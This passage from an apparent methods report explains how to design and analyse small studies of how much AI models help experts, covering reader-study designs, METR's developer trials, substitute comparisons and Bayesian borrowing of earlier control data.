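The two usually give very similar results. Both produce intervals meant to generalize to other readers and cases, which corresponds to keeping both τP and τT in the formula.

These studies often have five to 25 readers and a few hundred cases. In *Detection of Breast Cancer with Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz et al., 2019), 14 radiologists read 240 examinations with and without AI support. The average AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.89, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). A parallel-group trial with seven radiologists per arm would have had almost no chance of detecting it.

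The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, accepts such evidence. Its guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, first issued in 2012, recommends studies with multiple readers and cases to assess how a device affects clinicians' performance. In 2018 the agency authorized OsteoDetect, software that highlights likely wrist fractures, after a study in which 24 clinicians each read 200 cases. The analysis allowed for differences between readers.

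Uplift studies can only partly copy the design of radiology reader studies. Radiologists see so many images that after four weeks they hardly remember a particular one, so each case can serve as its own control. A virologist who has spent a day on a failed protocol will remember what was wrong with it. Reader studies also have a known right answer for every case, from a biopsy or later follow-up, whereas a virology protocol needs graders. The reader-study design suits short diagnostic tasks, such as finding the fault in a protocol or spotting malware in a piece of code, provided each person sees each task only once.

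An average over readers can hide harm to some of them. The Transmitter reports that when 50 professional mammography readers worked with and without computer-aided detection, the six most skilled detected significantly fewer of the difficult cancers with the aid. This result calls for caution because it covers only six readers selected from 50. If the researchers ranked readers by the same unaided readings that they then compared with the aided ones, some of the decline would be regression to the mean, since the top readers had probably also been lucky. Still, this kind of pattern matters when an agency uses a study of average professionals to draw conclusions about the best ones.

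### Asking how many experts benefit

Some psychologists think the average over people is the wrong thing to estimate. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend the small-N design, in which researchers take very many measurements from a handful of participants and analyse each person separately. Each participant counts as a replication of the experiment. They point out that some of the most durable findings in psychology, particularly about vision, came from such studies, and they blame many failed replications on weak measurement and vague theories more than on small samples.

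The argument is strong for vision because people's visual systems work in much the same way, so τP is small. If τP were 0.1, the standard error with five experts would have a floor of about 0.04, and adding more people would help little. The floor rises to 0.18 when τP is 0.4 and to 0.36 when it is 0.8. People seem likely to differ more in how much they gain from AI than in how they see, since the gain depends on their habits, their trust in the model and what they already know. It would be impressive if five virologists all showed a similarly large uplift, but if their results differed, an agency would be unsure what to expect from other virologists.

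Prevalence inference turns the individual results into a statement about other people. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, propose testing the effect in each participant separately, counting the significant results and estimating the share of the population that has the effect. If that share is γ, the chance that a randomly chosen person tests positive is

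γ × power + (1 − γ) × false-positive rate

Suppose 12 experts each do enough tasks for the test to almost certainly detect real uplift, and 9 of them show significant uplift at the 5% level. Solving for γ, the share of such experts whom AI helps, gives 74%. If every value of γ was equally likely beforehand, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 90%. Even five experts can support a useful claim, because if all five show significant uplift under the same assumptions, there is a 95% probability that AI helps at least 59% of such experts.

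This can show how uplift varies among experts, which an average does not. An average uplift of 0.3σ could mean that everyone gains a little, or that a third of experts gain 0.9σ and the rest gain nothing. An agency worried about misuse has more reason to fear the second case.

The drawback is that each person has to do many tasks. A single expert's estimated uplift has a standard error of 2σ/√m after m tasks, so detecting an individual uplift of 1σ with 80% power takes about 31 tasks, and 0.5σ takes about 125. That many tasks is feasible for radiologists reading images but not for virologists writing protocols. With fewer tasks, the number of significant results depends as much on the power of each test as on how many experts benefit. If 5 of 12 experts show significant uplift, the estimated prevalence of uplift is 39% if each individual test has full power, but 81% if power is 50%.

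METR's trial had too few tasks per developer to show whether the effect of AI differed between them. Becker and colleagues report that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but this isn't evidence that AI helped a minority. Individual estimates were so noisy that even if AI had slowed everyone down by exactly 19%, only about 70% of developers would have appeared slower.

### Several coin flips within one session

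A team can also randomize more than one thing in the same sitting. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports a trial that did this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. The trial tested whether an AI coding agent's opinions sway experts. It did not test uplift, because every participant had the agent.

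Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code analysing data on an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended whether to extend or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they made during the analysis, each with two defensible options: the measure of productivity, the method of comparison, which farms to include and how to weight them. For each choice and for the final recommendation, a separate coin flip secretly set which option Claude Code would favor. Claude Code had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly pointed against the option it favored.

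Participants followed the agent in 86% of decisions across the four analytical choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were 72 percentage points more likely to pick an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative (p < 0.001). On the final recommendation, the effect was 17 points and not significant (p = 0.069). Part of this contrast comes from the amount of data, since the four choices gave 200 decisions and the recommendation only 50. A simple comparison of 25 people with 25 others reliably detects only differences of about 39 points or more.

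The 17 points may also understate the agent's influence. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The earlier choices had already shaped the estimate on which people based their recommendation, and the measured effect of the last coin flip leaves out that influence. When one decision feeds into the next, randomizing each step measures that step's direct effect, and the total effect can be larger.

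The 50 people were a respectable sample of experts, but the trial had only one task, with synthetic data. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the participants knew the method but were new to the subject, and that nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. It also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither point casts doubt on an effect as large as 72 points. If the agent's influence varied between such decisions with an SD of 15 points, four decisions would still be enough to estimate the average to within about 15 points. That uncertainty would have been too large to support an effect of 17 points.

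The trial also suggests how similar one model's advice to different users can be. When the researchers ran the agent without instructions to favor anything, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. In an ordinary uplift study, experts with AI would then tend to make the same choices, good or bad, which is the reason to expect a large τT.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), also gives figures on uplift. Serious flaws in method or code affected 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 to 65 minutes. The coin flips don't support this comparison because they decided only what the agent favored, not who had an agent.

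In a study of virologists, a team could combine this technique with the independent segments that Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. Each person would work on four separate stages instead of one long protocol, and a coin flip would decide whether they could use AI for each stage. Twelve experts would contribute 48 results instead of 12, and the team would learn which stages AI helps with.

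## What can AI-assisted work be compared with when experts will not go without AI?

When experts refuse to work without AI, a team can give half of them an older model, or estimate how long the work would have taken a person alone. It can also try to make working without AI more acceptable by paying more or shortening sessions. Comparing two models shows only what the newer one adds, while the other options can be used to estimate total uplift, the difference between working with AI and working without it.

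### METR's second trial

METR ran into this problem when it followed up its 2025 trial of AI coding tools (Becker, Rush et al., 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). The new trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten of the original 16, and covered more than 800 tasks. A coin flip again decided whether the developer could use AI on each task.

For the ten returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time when AI was allowed, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger but does not trust its data to show by how much.

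The main reason is that many developers no longer accepted having a coin flip decide whether they could use AI. More of them than before said they did not want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting bugs that AI could fix in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some were also less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them.

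The first trial had paid $150 an hour. METR believes that the lower rate contributed to the refusals but that higher expectations of AI mattered more. That is plausible, but pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the trial can't show how many refusals a higher rate would have prevented.

Even the completed tasks were harder to interpret than in 2025. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it unclear how long a task had taken them. Others said the quality of the finished work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

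### How missing tasks bias the estimate

Suppose a developer has 100 bugs to fix, and each would take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 routine bugs and 60% on the other 40, so the average saving is 30%. The developer now withholds some of the bugs on which AI helps most:

| High-uplift bugs withheld | Bugs in the study | Average saving in the study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 30% |
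| 20 | 80 | 22.5% |
| 30 | 70 | 17% |
| All 40 | 60 | 10% |

Each of these figures is correct for the bugs in the study. A larger sample would narrow the interval around 17% but would not move the estimate closer to 30%. People refusing to take part at all has the same effect if those who refuse are the ones AI helps most.

The bias runs in this direction only if developers can tell where AI will help. METR's first trial gives some reason to doubt that they can, because its developers expected AI to speed them up and it slowed them down. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, checked this with data from the second trial. AI reduced the time by about 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the rest. This suggests the forecasts have some predictive value, but TFD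 reports no uncertainty intervals and chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large gap.

TFD also tried a rough adjustment for the missing data, which raises the time saving from 6% across the whole sample to about 20%. The adjustment assumes that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the sample. TFD rightly presents the figure as a way to explore the problem and not as a correction, because the missing tasks may be unlike any in the sample. If developers withheld 30% of their tasks and AI saved 25% of the time on those, the average saving over all tasks would be about 12%. If AI saved 90%, as in the example of 2 hours instead of 20, the average would be 31%. The trial did not record what share of tasks developers withheld or how much time AI saved on them.

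When people withhold tasks before the coin flip, the comparison is still fair for the tasks that remain. But if they abandon tasks because they were assigned to work without AI, the two sets of finished tasks are no longer comparable. Suppose that nine of ten tasks take an hour without AI, the tenth takes 11 hours, and AI halves the time for each, so the average falls from 2 hours to 1. If the developer abandons the 11-hour task when AI is not allowed, the average without AI is also 1 hour, and AI appears to save nothing. METR analyses logarithms of time, which give long tasks less weight, but even then the saving would appear to be 36% instead of 50%. Adjusting for forecasts helps with tasks that people expected to be long, but not with those that turned out unexpectedly hard.

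A team can limit both problems. It can ask experts to list all their upcoming tasks, with forecasts, before they decide which ones to submit, so that it knows how many are missing and of what kind. When an expert abandons a task, the team can record the time spent and treat it as a lower bound on the true time. The team can also randomize so that AI is allowed on more than half of the tasks. If AI is allowed on 80% of tasks, an expert works without it on only one task in five, but the study needs about 56% more tasks than with an even split to reach the same precision. At 90%, it needs nearly three times as many.

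### What each substitute measures

| Comparison | Question it answers | Total uplift or gain over an earlier model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An older AI model | How much more does the new model help? | Gain over the earlier model |
| Estimated time without AI | How much work does AI appear to replace? | Total uplift, based on judgement |
| AI working alone | What does the expert add to the AI model? | Neither |
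| Short sessions at higher pay, with and without AI | How much does AI help on short tasks? | Total uplift |
| AI for all of a person's tasks or for none | How much does AI help over a whole period of work? | Total uplift, among people who accept either condition |

### A newer model against an older one

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot in which every participant had AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

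This design removes most reasons to refuse. Because the task is fixed, participants also cannot withhold the work on which AI helps most. Counting only active human time excludes time that participants spend on other things while the agent works, but it also leaves out the hours when only the AI model is working. A team could hide which model each person has, though experienced users might still guess. This is impossible when half of the participants have no AI.

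The 1.8 is a ratio of times and doesn't show how much better the final script was. When progress on a task slows over time, a large time saving can correspond to a small difference in the result. If each doubling of the hours worked cut the script's running time by 10%, a 1.8-fold speed-up would mean that after eight hours, the scripts made with Fable 5 ran only about 9% faster.

The pilot also had only one task, so it could not show how much the speed-up varies across tasks. Optimizing a script gives quick, exact feedback on every attempt. The newer model's advantage might be larger or smaller in work where feedback takes weeks, as it often does in virology.

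Comparing two models, as in the Beam trial, does not by itself show total uplift. To estimate that, a team also needs an earlier trial of the older model against no AI, preferably with similar people and tasks. Suppose experts in that earlier trial worked 1.5 times as fast with the older model as with no AI, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 2.25. In a new trial, experts work 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.7. Multiplying the two estimates gives a total speed-up of 2.7 times, but with a wider interval, from about 1.5 to 4.8.

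Repeated comparisons with the latest predecessor can also miss a large total change. If each of five successive models adds 0.3 SD, experts gain 1.5 SD in all, but a trial with 25 experts per arm has less than a 20% chance of detecting any given step. A developer can avoid this by keeping the same old model as the comparison for several years, as long as experts will still accept it.

Sometimes an outside event takes a model away from everyone. In June 2026, a US export control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used it and compared them with 8,908 who never had. Most of the 297 switched to Opus 4.8. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a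 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

Since nobody chose the ban, refusals could not bias this result. But the share of pull requests merged is a weak measure of uplift. The same developers had already merged 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the share could rise by at most 7 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, so a merge mostly reflects whether developers were satisfied with their own work. The result is therefore compatible with METR's pilot, which measured time on a task with a clear score and used an older comparison model. Hua also cites studies of Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which come closer to measuring total uplift because people lost the tool altogether. For a specialty with a few dozen members, such events are rare, and researchers may have no usable public record of the work.

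### Estimates of how long the work would have taken

Another option is to let everyone use AI and ask experts how long the same work would have taken without it. Anthropic did this in an exercise where six biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, used Claude Mythos 5. Each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy against a hypothetical engineered strain of a fungus that attacks rice. The expert graders estimated that the strategies and protocols would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI tools, with an average of 72.5.

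With eight-hour days, the average estimate of 72.5 days is 580 hours, or 36 times as long as the exercise. But each team had two people, so if the graders meant one person's working days, the estimate should be compared with 32 person-hours, and the ratio falls to 18. The lowest and highest estimates give ratios of 20 and 48 when compared with the length of the exercise, and 10 and 24 when compared with person-hours.

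This range shows only how much the estimates differed, and the graders could all be wrong in the same direction. People often underestimate how long a project will take, which would make the real saving larger than these ratios suggest. The graders may instead have overestimated the saving if they judged the effort by the length and detail of the plans. Anthropic also reports that its red-teamers found that Mythos 5 tends to over-engineer and to favor complex designs, so a biologist working alone might have chosen a simpler plan that took 20 days and served the purpose equally well.

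A more general difficulty is that AI changes what people choose to do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ widely. If AI takes one hour to produce an analysis that would have taken a virologist 40 hours, it saves 39 hours only if the virologist would have done the analysis without AI. If the analysis was worth no more than five hours' work, 39 hours greatly overstates the benefit.

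For the same reason, adding up estimated times for everything that people do with AI gives at best an upper limit on productivity gains. METR's Amy Deng examined this approach with 5,305 transcripts of staff working with Claude Code, and METR presents the analysis as a way to find that upper limit.

Participants' own estimates cost even less to collect. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent estimated that AI had changed the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, but METR sees reasons to doubt the size of the effect.

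A team can test the graders by including some projects that people completed without AI in a known amount of time. If the graders estimate 30 days for projects that took 20, their other estimates are probably too high as well. The test projects should resemble the AI-assisted work in length and polish, or a correction based on them may not apply.

The blog post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a more systematic version. Researchers would make a single estimate of how long each of about 50 tasks takes without AI, then time people doing the tasks with each new model. One example task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated to take 80 hours without AI. If the average task took an hour with AI, testing each new model would cost roughly $10,000, or perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field.

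Such a set of tasks would track progress between models better than it would measure total uplift. If the interpreter really takes 60 hours, every model's speed-up on it is overstated by a third, but the ratio between two models' speed-ups is still right. Each round would need new people, or at least tasks the participants had not done before, because someone who has already built an interpreter will build a second one faster.

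Researchers can also compare AI-assisted work with past output instead of an estimate. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), of METR, infers from this that coding agents more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. That depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the inference. A comparison over several years also includes the effects of any other changes at the company, not just those of AI.

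### The AI model on its own

A team can compare AI-assisted work with the work of the AI model alone, which needs no participants and can be repeated many times. But this comparison measures how much the experts improve on the model's performance rather than uplift. Suppose virologists average 54 points without the model and 62 with it, while the model alone scores 60. The virologists add 2 points to the model's score, but uplift is 8 points. The team can't calculate that uplift without the virologists' unassisted score.

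The AI-only arm is still worth including because it helps to interpret the other results. In Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, protocols that the model wrote alone had slightly fewer critical failures on average than those that biologists wrote with it. The difference means little with so few runs and people, but there is no sign that the biologists improved on the model's own protocols. When a trial shows no such improvement, a shortage of experts matters less because the model's unaided score indicates roughly what a competent user could get from it.

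The gap between the model's score and that of unaided experts is a minimum for uplift only among people who know when to rely on the model. They should do at least as well with AI as the model does alone, because they could hand in its answer. But novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues often scored below the models they were using.

### Making it acceptable to work without AI

Estimating total uplift without relying on someone's judgement still requires people who work without AI. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. An expert who would refuse to give up AI for months may agree to do so for a day, and a supervised session makes it easier to check that people follow the rules. The result then applies to work that fits into a day. If AI saves the most time on projects lasting weeks, the estimate will be too low.

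A study with few participants can afford to pay them more. If tasks took two hours on average, as in the first trial, 800 tasks would cost about $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. Twelve experts working two eight-hour days would cost under $60,000 even at $300 an hour. Pay should be the same with and without AI, because a bonus for unaided work could change how hard people try. When time is the outcome, a fixed fee per task is better than an hourly wage, which rewards slow work.

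A team can also randomize people instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then have no reason to save particular tasks for AI. METR points out that this worsens selection bias in who takes part and lowers power. Someone who dislikes giving up AI for half of their tasks will be even less willing to give it up for all of them. If METR's 57 developers had each provided one score in such a trial, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 0.74 SD. Giving each person several tasks would reduce the noise in each score, but differences in skill between people would remain.

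Refusals do the most harm when they come after people learn their assignment. If 20 experts join and five of the ten in the arm without AI then leave, the remaining five may be those who never found AI useful. The team should enroll only people who agree in advance to accept either condition, and hold back part of the payment until the end. It should also report how many people declined and how much those people already use AI. Enrolling this way means the estimate will apply to a narrower group, but the comparison within that group will be fair.

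Even if experts cooperate fully, those who have relied on AI for two years may work more slowly without it than they did before they started using it. One developer in METR's second trial compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A trial would count any such slowdown as part of total uplift. That is appropriate if an agency wants to know what would happen if experts lost access tomorrow, but the estimate will be too high if the agency wants to know how much AI has added to what experts could do before they had it.

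## How much can be borrowed from earlier studies and expert forecasts?

A study with few qualified participants can borrow from earlier studies by including their data in its analysis, at full or reduced weight. But one earlier study, however large, usually adds the equivalent of only a few participants, because groups working without AI differ from one study to the next. A team can also turn expert forecasts into a prior, but this is risky in a small study because the data may be too weak to correct a wrong forecast.

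### Updating as a weighted average

A Bayesian analysis combines a prior with new data to produce a posterior, which is the updated probability distribution. If the prior and the data both follow bell curves, the posterior average is a weighted average of the two:

posterior average = (prior precision × prior average + data precision × data average) / (prior precision + data precision)

Precision is 1 divided by the variance, and the posterior's precision is the sum of the prior's precision and the data's. If scores are measured in standard deviations, the average of n people's scores has a variance of 1/n, so its precision is n.

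In Anthropic's virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview, the internet-only arm had six people. The company's earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5 had 11. Suppose, with invented scores, that the new six averaged 50 points out of 100 and the earlier 11 averaged 56. An analyst who uses the earlier group as a prior at full weight gets

(11 × 56 + 6 × 50) / (11 + 6) ≈ 53.9 points

This estimate is as precise as one from 17 people. For the comparison with the 12 people who used Mythos Preview, the minimum detectable effect falls from 1.40 SD to 1.06 SD. Even unlimited earlier controls could not bring it below 0.81 SD, because the AI arm would still have only 12 people.

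A prior's effective sample size is the number of new participants it is worth, which is 11 in this case. Giving the 11 earlier participants full weight would be fair only if both groups came from the same population and worked under the same conditions. The earlier group had four days for the task and the new group had three, so the earlier participants should count for less.

### How to discount an earlier study

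The simplest discount is the power prior, which the statisticians Ibrahim and Chen proposed. As *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* defines it, the analyst raises the likelihood of the earlier data to a power a between 0 and 1:

power prior ∝ (likelihood of earlier data)ᵃ × initial prior

The likelihood is the probability of the earlier data for each possible value of the control average. The analyst ignores the earlier study if the weight a is 0 and pools it fully with the new one if a is 1. When estimating an average, n earlier people count as a × n people. At half weight, the 11 earlier people count as 5.5, which gives the control arm the equivalent of 11.5 people and an estimated average of 52.9 points.

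There is usually no more evidence for giving earlier data a weight of 0.5 than for 0.2 or 0.8. The review *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* calls the choice of weight essential and often hard to make. Some methods estimate the weight from the data, but one earlier group and one new group provide very little information about it.

The meta-analytic-predictive prior, from Neuenschwander and colleagues, starts from the reason for discounting. It assumes that each study has its own true control average, and that these averages vary around an overall mean with an SD of τ. The analyst combines the earlier studies, predicts the control average in the next one and uses that prediction as the prior. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes software for this. For a single earlier study, Röver and Friede (2025),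 in *Meta-analytic-predictive priors based on a single study*, derive a simple formula. In the notation used here, it is

variance of the prior = 1/n + 2τ²

The term 1/n reflects chance in who took part in the earlier study. The term τ² counts twice because the earlier study and the new one can each differ from the overall mean. If τ is 0.3 SD, then

effective sample size = 1 / (1/11 + 2 × 0.09) ≈ 3.7

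The earlier 11 people are therefore worth about 4, and the whole control arm is worth about 10. The result depends heavily on τ:

| Assumed τ | Worth of 11 earlier controls | Worth of 1,000 earlier controls | Equivalent weight a for the 11 | Minimum detectable effect, 12 with AI and 6 new controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.06 SD |
| 0.1 SD | 9.0 | 48 | 0.82 | 1.08 SD |
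| 0.2 SD | 5.9 | 12 | 0.53 | 1.15 SD |
| 0.3 SD | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.34 | 1.21 SD |
| 0.5 SD | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.15 | 1.29 SD |

At τ = 0.3, a thousand earlier controls from one study are worth fewer than six new controls. Several small studies are worth more than one huge one because differences between studies partly average out. Three earlier studies with 11 controls each would be worth about 7 new controls, and ten such studies about 9. The limit as more studies are added is 11.

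Hobbs and colleagues' commensurate prior leaves out the overall mean. It centres the new study's control average directly on the earlier one, as *Incorporating historical controls in clinical trials with longitudinal outcomes* explains:

new control average ~ Normal(earlier control average, d²)

Here d is the typical difference between the two true averages. With only one earlier study, this method gives the same prior as the meta-analytic-predictive approach if d² = 2τ². For example, if τ is 0.3 SD, two studies typically differ by 0.42 SD. A virologist can probably judge that difference more easily than τ itself. The choice of method therefore matters much less than the value chosen for d or τ.

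The analyst has to assume a value for τ, the standard deviation between studies, because one earlier average contains no information about it. Röver and Friede show that after one study, the posterior for τ is the same as the prior. Two or three studies help little. Even if three studies had measured their control averages exactly, the 95% interval for τ would run from half the estimate to six times the estimate.

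Röver and Friede's main example shows how much this assumption matters. A trial of the drug ramipril in children with Alport syndrome, a rare kidney disease, recruited only 20 patients. Its hazard ratio, which compares the rate of disease progression with and without the drug, was 0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 2.20. The analysts also had observational data on 70 patients. They gave τ a prior that allowed for moderate to fairly large differences, and under that prior the 70 patients counted as 26. They would have counted as 46 if the prior's scale had been halved, and as 13 if it had been doubled.

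The combined estimate was 0.52, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.39. On a logarithmic scale this interval is a third narrower, and narrowing it that much without borrowing would have taken about 24 more patients. The interval still includes 1, the value for no effect. The figure of 26 depends on the definition of effective sample size, since the simple variance formula used for the virology example gives about 20.

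### When the earlier and new data disagree

Statisticians call a large gap between the prior and the new results prior-data conflict. With a fixed discount, the earlier study keeps the same share of the estimate however wide the gap. Schmidli and colleagues' robust mixture prior avoids this by including the possibility that the earlier data are irrelevant:

robust prior = (1 − w) × prior from earlier studies + w × vague prior

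*Selection Bias in Hybrid Randomized Controlled Trials Using External Controls* explains that the weight w is the probability of conflict, which the analyst specifies in advance. When the new data arrive, Bayes' theorem shifts weight to whichever part of the mixture predicted them better. The next table compares the methods for the six new and 11 earlier controls. The mixture starts with equal weight on the earlier group, taken at face value, and on a vague prior worth one person.

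| Gap between the two control averages | Shift towards the earlier average, half weight | Shift, τ = 0.3 SD | Shift, robust mixture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.19 SD | 0.22 SD |
| 1 SD | 0.48 SD | 0.38 SD | 0.30 SD |
| 2 SD | 0.96 SD | 0.76 SD | 0.29 SD |

The mixture limits the damage from a gap of 2 SD but barely helps with one of 0.5 SD. No automatic method can do much better with groups this small, because the averages of six and 11 people often differ by half an SD by chance, and a test would detect a true difference of that size only about 17% of the time. Methods that adjust the discount to the observed gap, called dynamic borrowing, therefore protect a small study against large mismatches but do little against moderate ones.

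Sometimes an analyst can predict the direction of the mismatch. The earlier virology controls had an extra day, which may have helped them. If so, borrowing from them would raise the estimated control average and understate how useful Mythos Preview was, which is the more dangerous error in a safety test. Hampson, Whitehead and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian methods for the design and interpretation of clinical trials*, argue that it is unrealistic to treat studies as interchangeable when they differ in a predictable way. The analyst should then shift the prior by the expected difference and widen it to reflect uncertainty about that difference. For the virology trial, this would mean estimating the effect of an extra day on performance.

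### What is safe to borrow as AI changes

The spread of scores is probably the safest thing to borrow. A better estimate of the SD lowers the t-test's threshold for significance. If the analyst also used the spread within the two groups of the Opus 4.5 trial, the exact minimum detectable effect for arms of 12 and 6 would fall from 1.49 SD to about 1.44 SD. In Anthropic's trial with seven chemists in one arm and three in the other, an SD from 30 comparable earlier participants would reduce the minimum detectable effect from 2.2 SD to about 2.0 SD. These gains are small, but the risk is also small, because a wrong SD makes the interval too narrow or too wide without changing the estimate.

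The relative difficulty of tasks should also stay fairly stable. If virologists without AI found one failed protocol much harder to diagnose than another two years ago, they will probably still find it harder, unless someone has published the answer. A team can use old scores to balance tasks between conditions, or to adjust for difficulty when experts work on different tasks. Earlier estimates of grader reliability and of the correlation between a person's scores in different sessions are also useful for planning.

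Control averages are less stable. Search engines now put AI-written answers in their results, so "internet only" no longer means what it did a few years ago. Experts who have come to rely on AI may also do worse without it. A team should borrow a control average only from a recent study with the same tasks, time limit and kind of participant, and even then should give it reduced weight.

Estimates of uplift are the least safe to borrow because the AI model has changed since the earlier study. In METR's first trial of AI coding tools, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, while in the second, tasks took returning developers 18% less time. An analyst who used the first result at full weight as a prior for the second would have concluded that tasks still took the returning developers about 9% longer with AI, because the first result had a narrower interval.

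Analysts also can't safely assume that each new model will improve results. In Anthropic's virology trials, average results got worse from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then improved with Mythos Preview. Older uplift results are more useful if the new trial includes an arm with the older model, because the analyst can then check whether the old result still holds.

### Does borrowing add power?

If a study must keep its false-positive rate at 5% in all circumstances, borrowing typically adds no power. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) proves this. The earlier results are fixed numbers once the new trial starts, so any rule for combining them with new data is a rule about the new data alone. For many common comparisons, including one between two averages with a known SD, statisticians know which rule has the highest power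 at a given false-positive rate, and a rule that borrows can at best equal it.

Their example is a trial of a drug in 40 children, where the drug is worth pursuing if more than 20% respond. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. The analyst declares success if the posterior probability that the children's response rate exceeds 20% is high enough, usually above 95%.

| Use of the adult data | Responses needed among 40 children | False-positive rate | Power if 30% of children respond |
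| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |
| Half weight | 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| Weight set by how similar the results are | 11 | 16% | 69% |
| Either method, with a stricter threshold to keep false positives below 5% | 13 | 4.3% | 42% |

The adult results make the analyst more willing to believe the drug works, so fewer children have to respond for the trial to count as a success. This raises both power and the false positive rate, as a laxer threshold would, and making the threshold strict again removes both effects. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) calls this result well known but describes a partial exception for basket trials, which test one treatment in several related groups at once. No single test is best against every pattern of effects across the groups, so borrowing between groups can improve power for the patterns researchers consider most relevant.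 An uplift study of virologists, chemists and malware analysts might benefit in the same way, although most borrowing methods would still not keep the false positive rate at 5%.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues recommend giving up strict control of false positives rather than giving up borrowing, and asking whether the earlier information can be trusted. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which the permitted rise in false positives depends on how much the new controls differ from the earlier ones.

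Bayesians reply that strict control of the false-positive rate is the wrong standard. Friede and Röver (2026), in *Discussion on "Principled type I error rate inflation"*, object to calculations that hold the earlier results fixed while letting the true control average take any value. If the two studies share a control average, as the simple model assumes, a large gap between them is very unlikely, and a false-positive rate calculated for such a gap describes a case where the model is wrong. On this view, anyone worried about that case should include the possible difference in the model, for example through τ, rather than change the decision threshold.

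*Beyond the classical type I error* (Best, Ajimi and colleagues, 2023) suggests averaging the false-positive rate over the situations the analyst considers plausible. When a study borrows control data, this average stays at the intended level, at least in large samples, if the analyst's prior matches reality. In the virology example with a known SD, if τ is 0.3 and the analyst assumes 0.3, borrowing raises the average power to detect an uplift of 1 SD from 52% to 64%, and the false-positive rate averages 5%. If τ is 0.6 but the analyst still assumes 0.3, the false-positive rate averages 10%.

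Friede and Röver are right that a worst case over impossible situations is a poor guide, but their remedy depends on τ, which has to be chosen by judgement when there are only one or two earlier studies. An agency should therefore ask for the result without borrowing and for the value of τ at which the conclusion would change. For example, if the two virology control groups had the same average, an estimated uplift of 0.88 SD would be significant only if τ were below about 0.4. Readers could then decide whether a τ of 0.4 is plausible.

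### Turning expert opinion into a prior

When no earlier studies are worth borrowing from, a team can ask experts what they expect. Hampson and colleagues did this for MYPAN, a trial in childhood polyarteritis nodosa, a severe inflammation of the blood vessels that affects about one child in a million. The standard drug, cyclophosphamide, works but can cause infertility and cancer. The trial was designed to test whether a gentler drug, mycophenolate mofetil, was at most 10 percentage points worse at bringing about remission within six months. A conventional trial would have needed 513 children per arm and well over 30 years, but the team hoped to recruit 40 children in four years.

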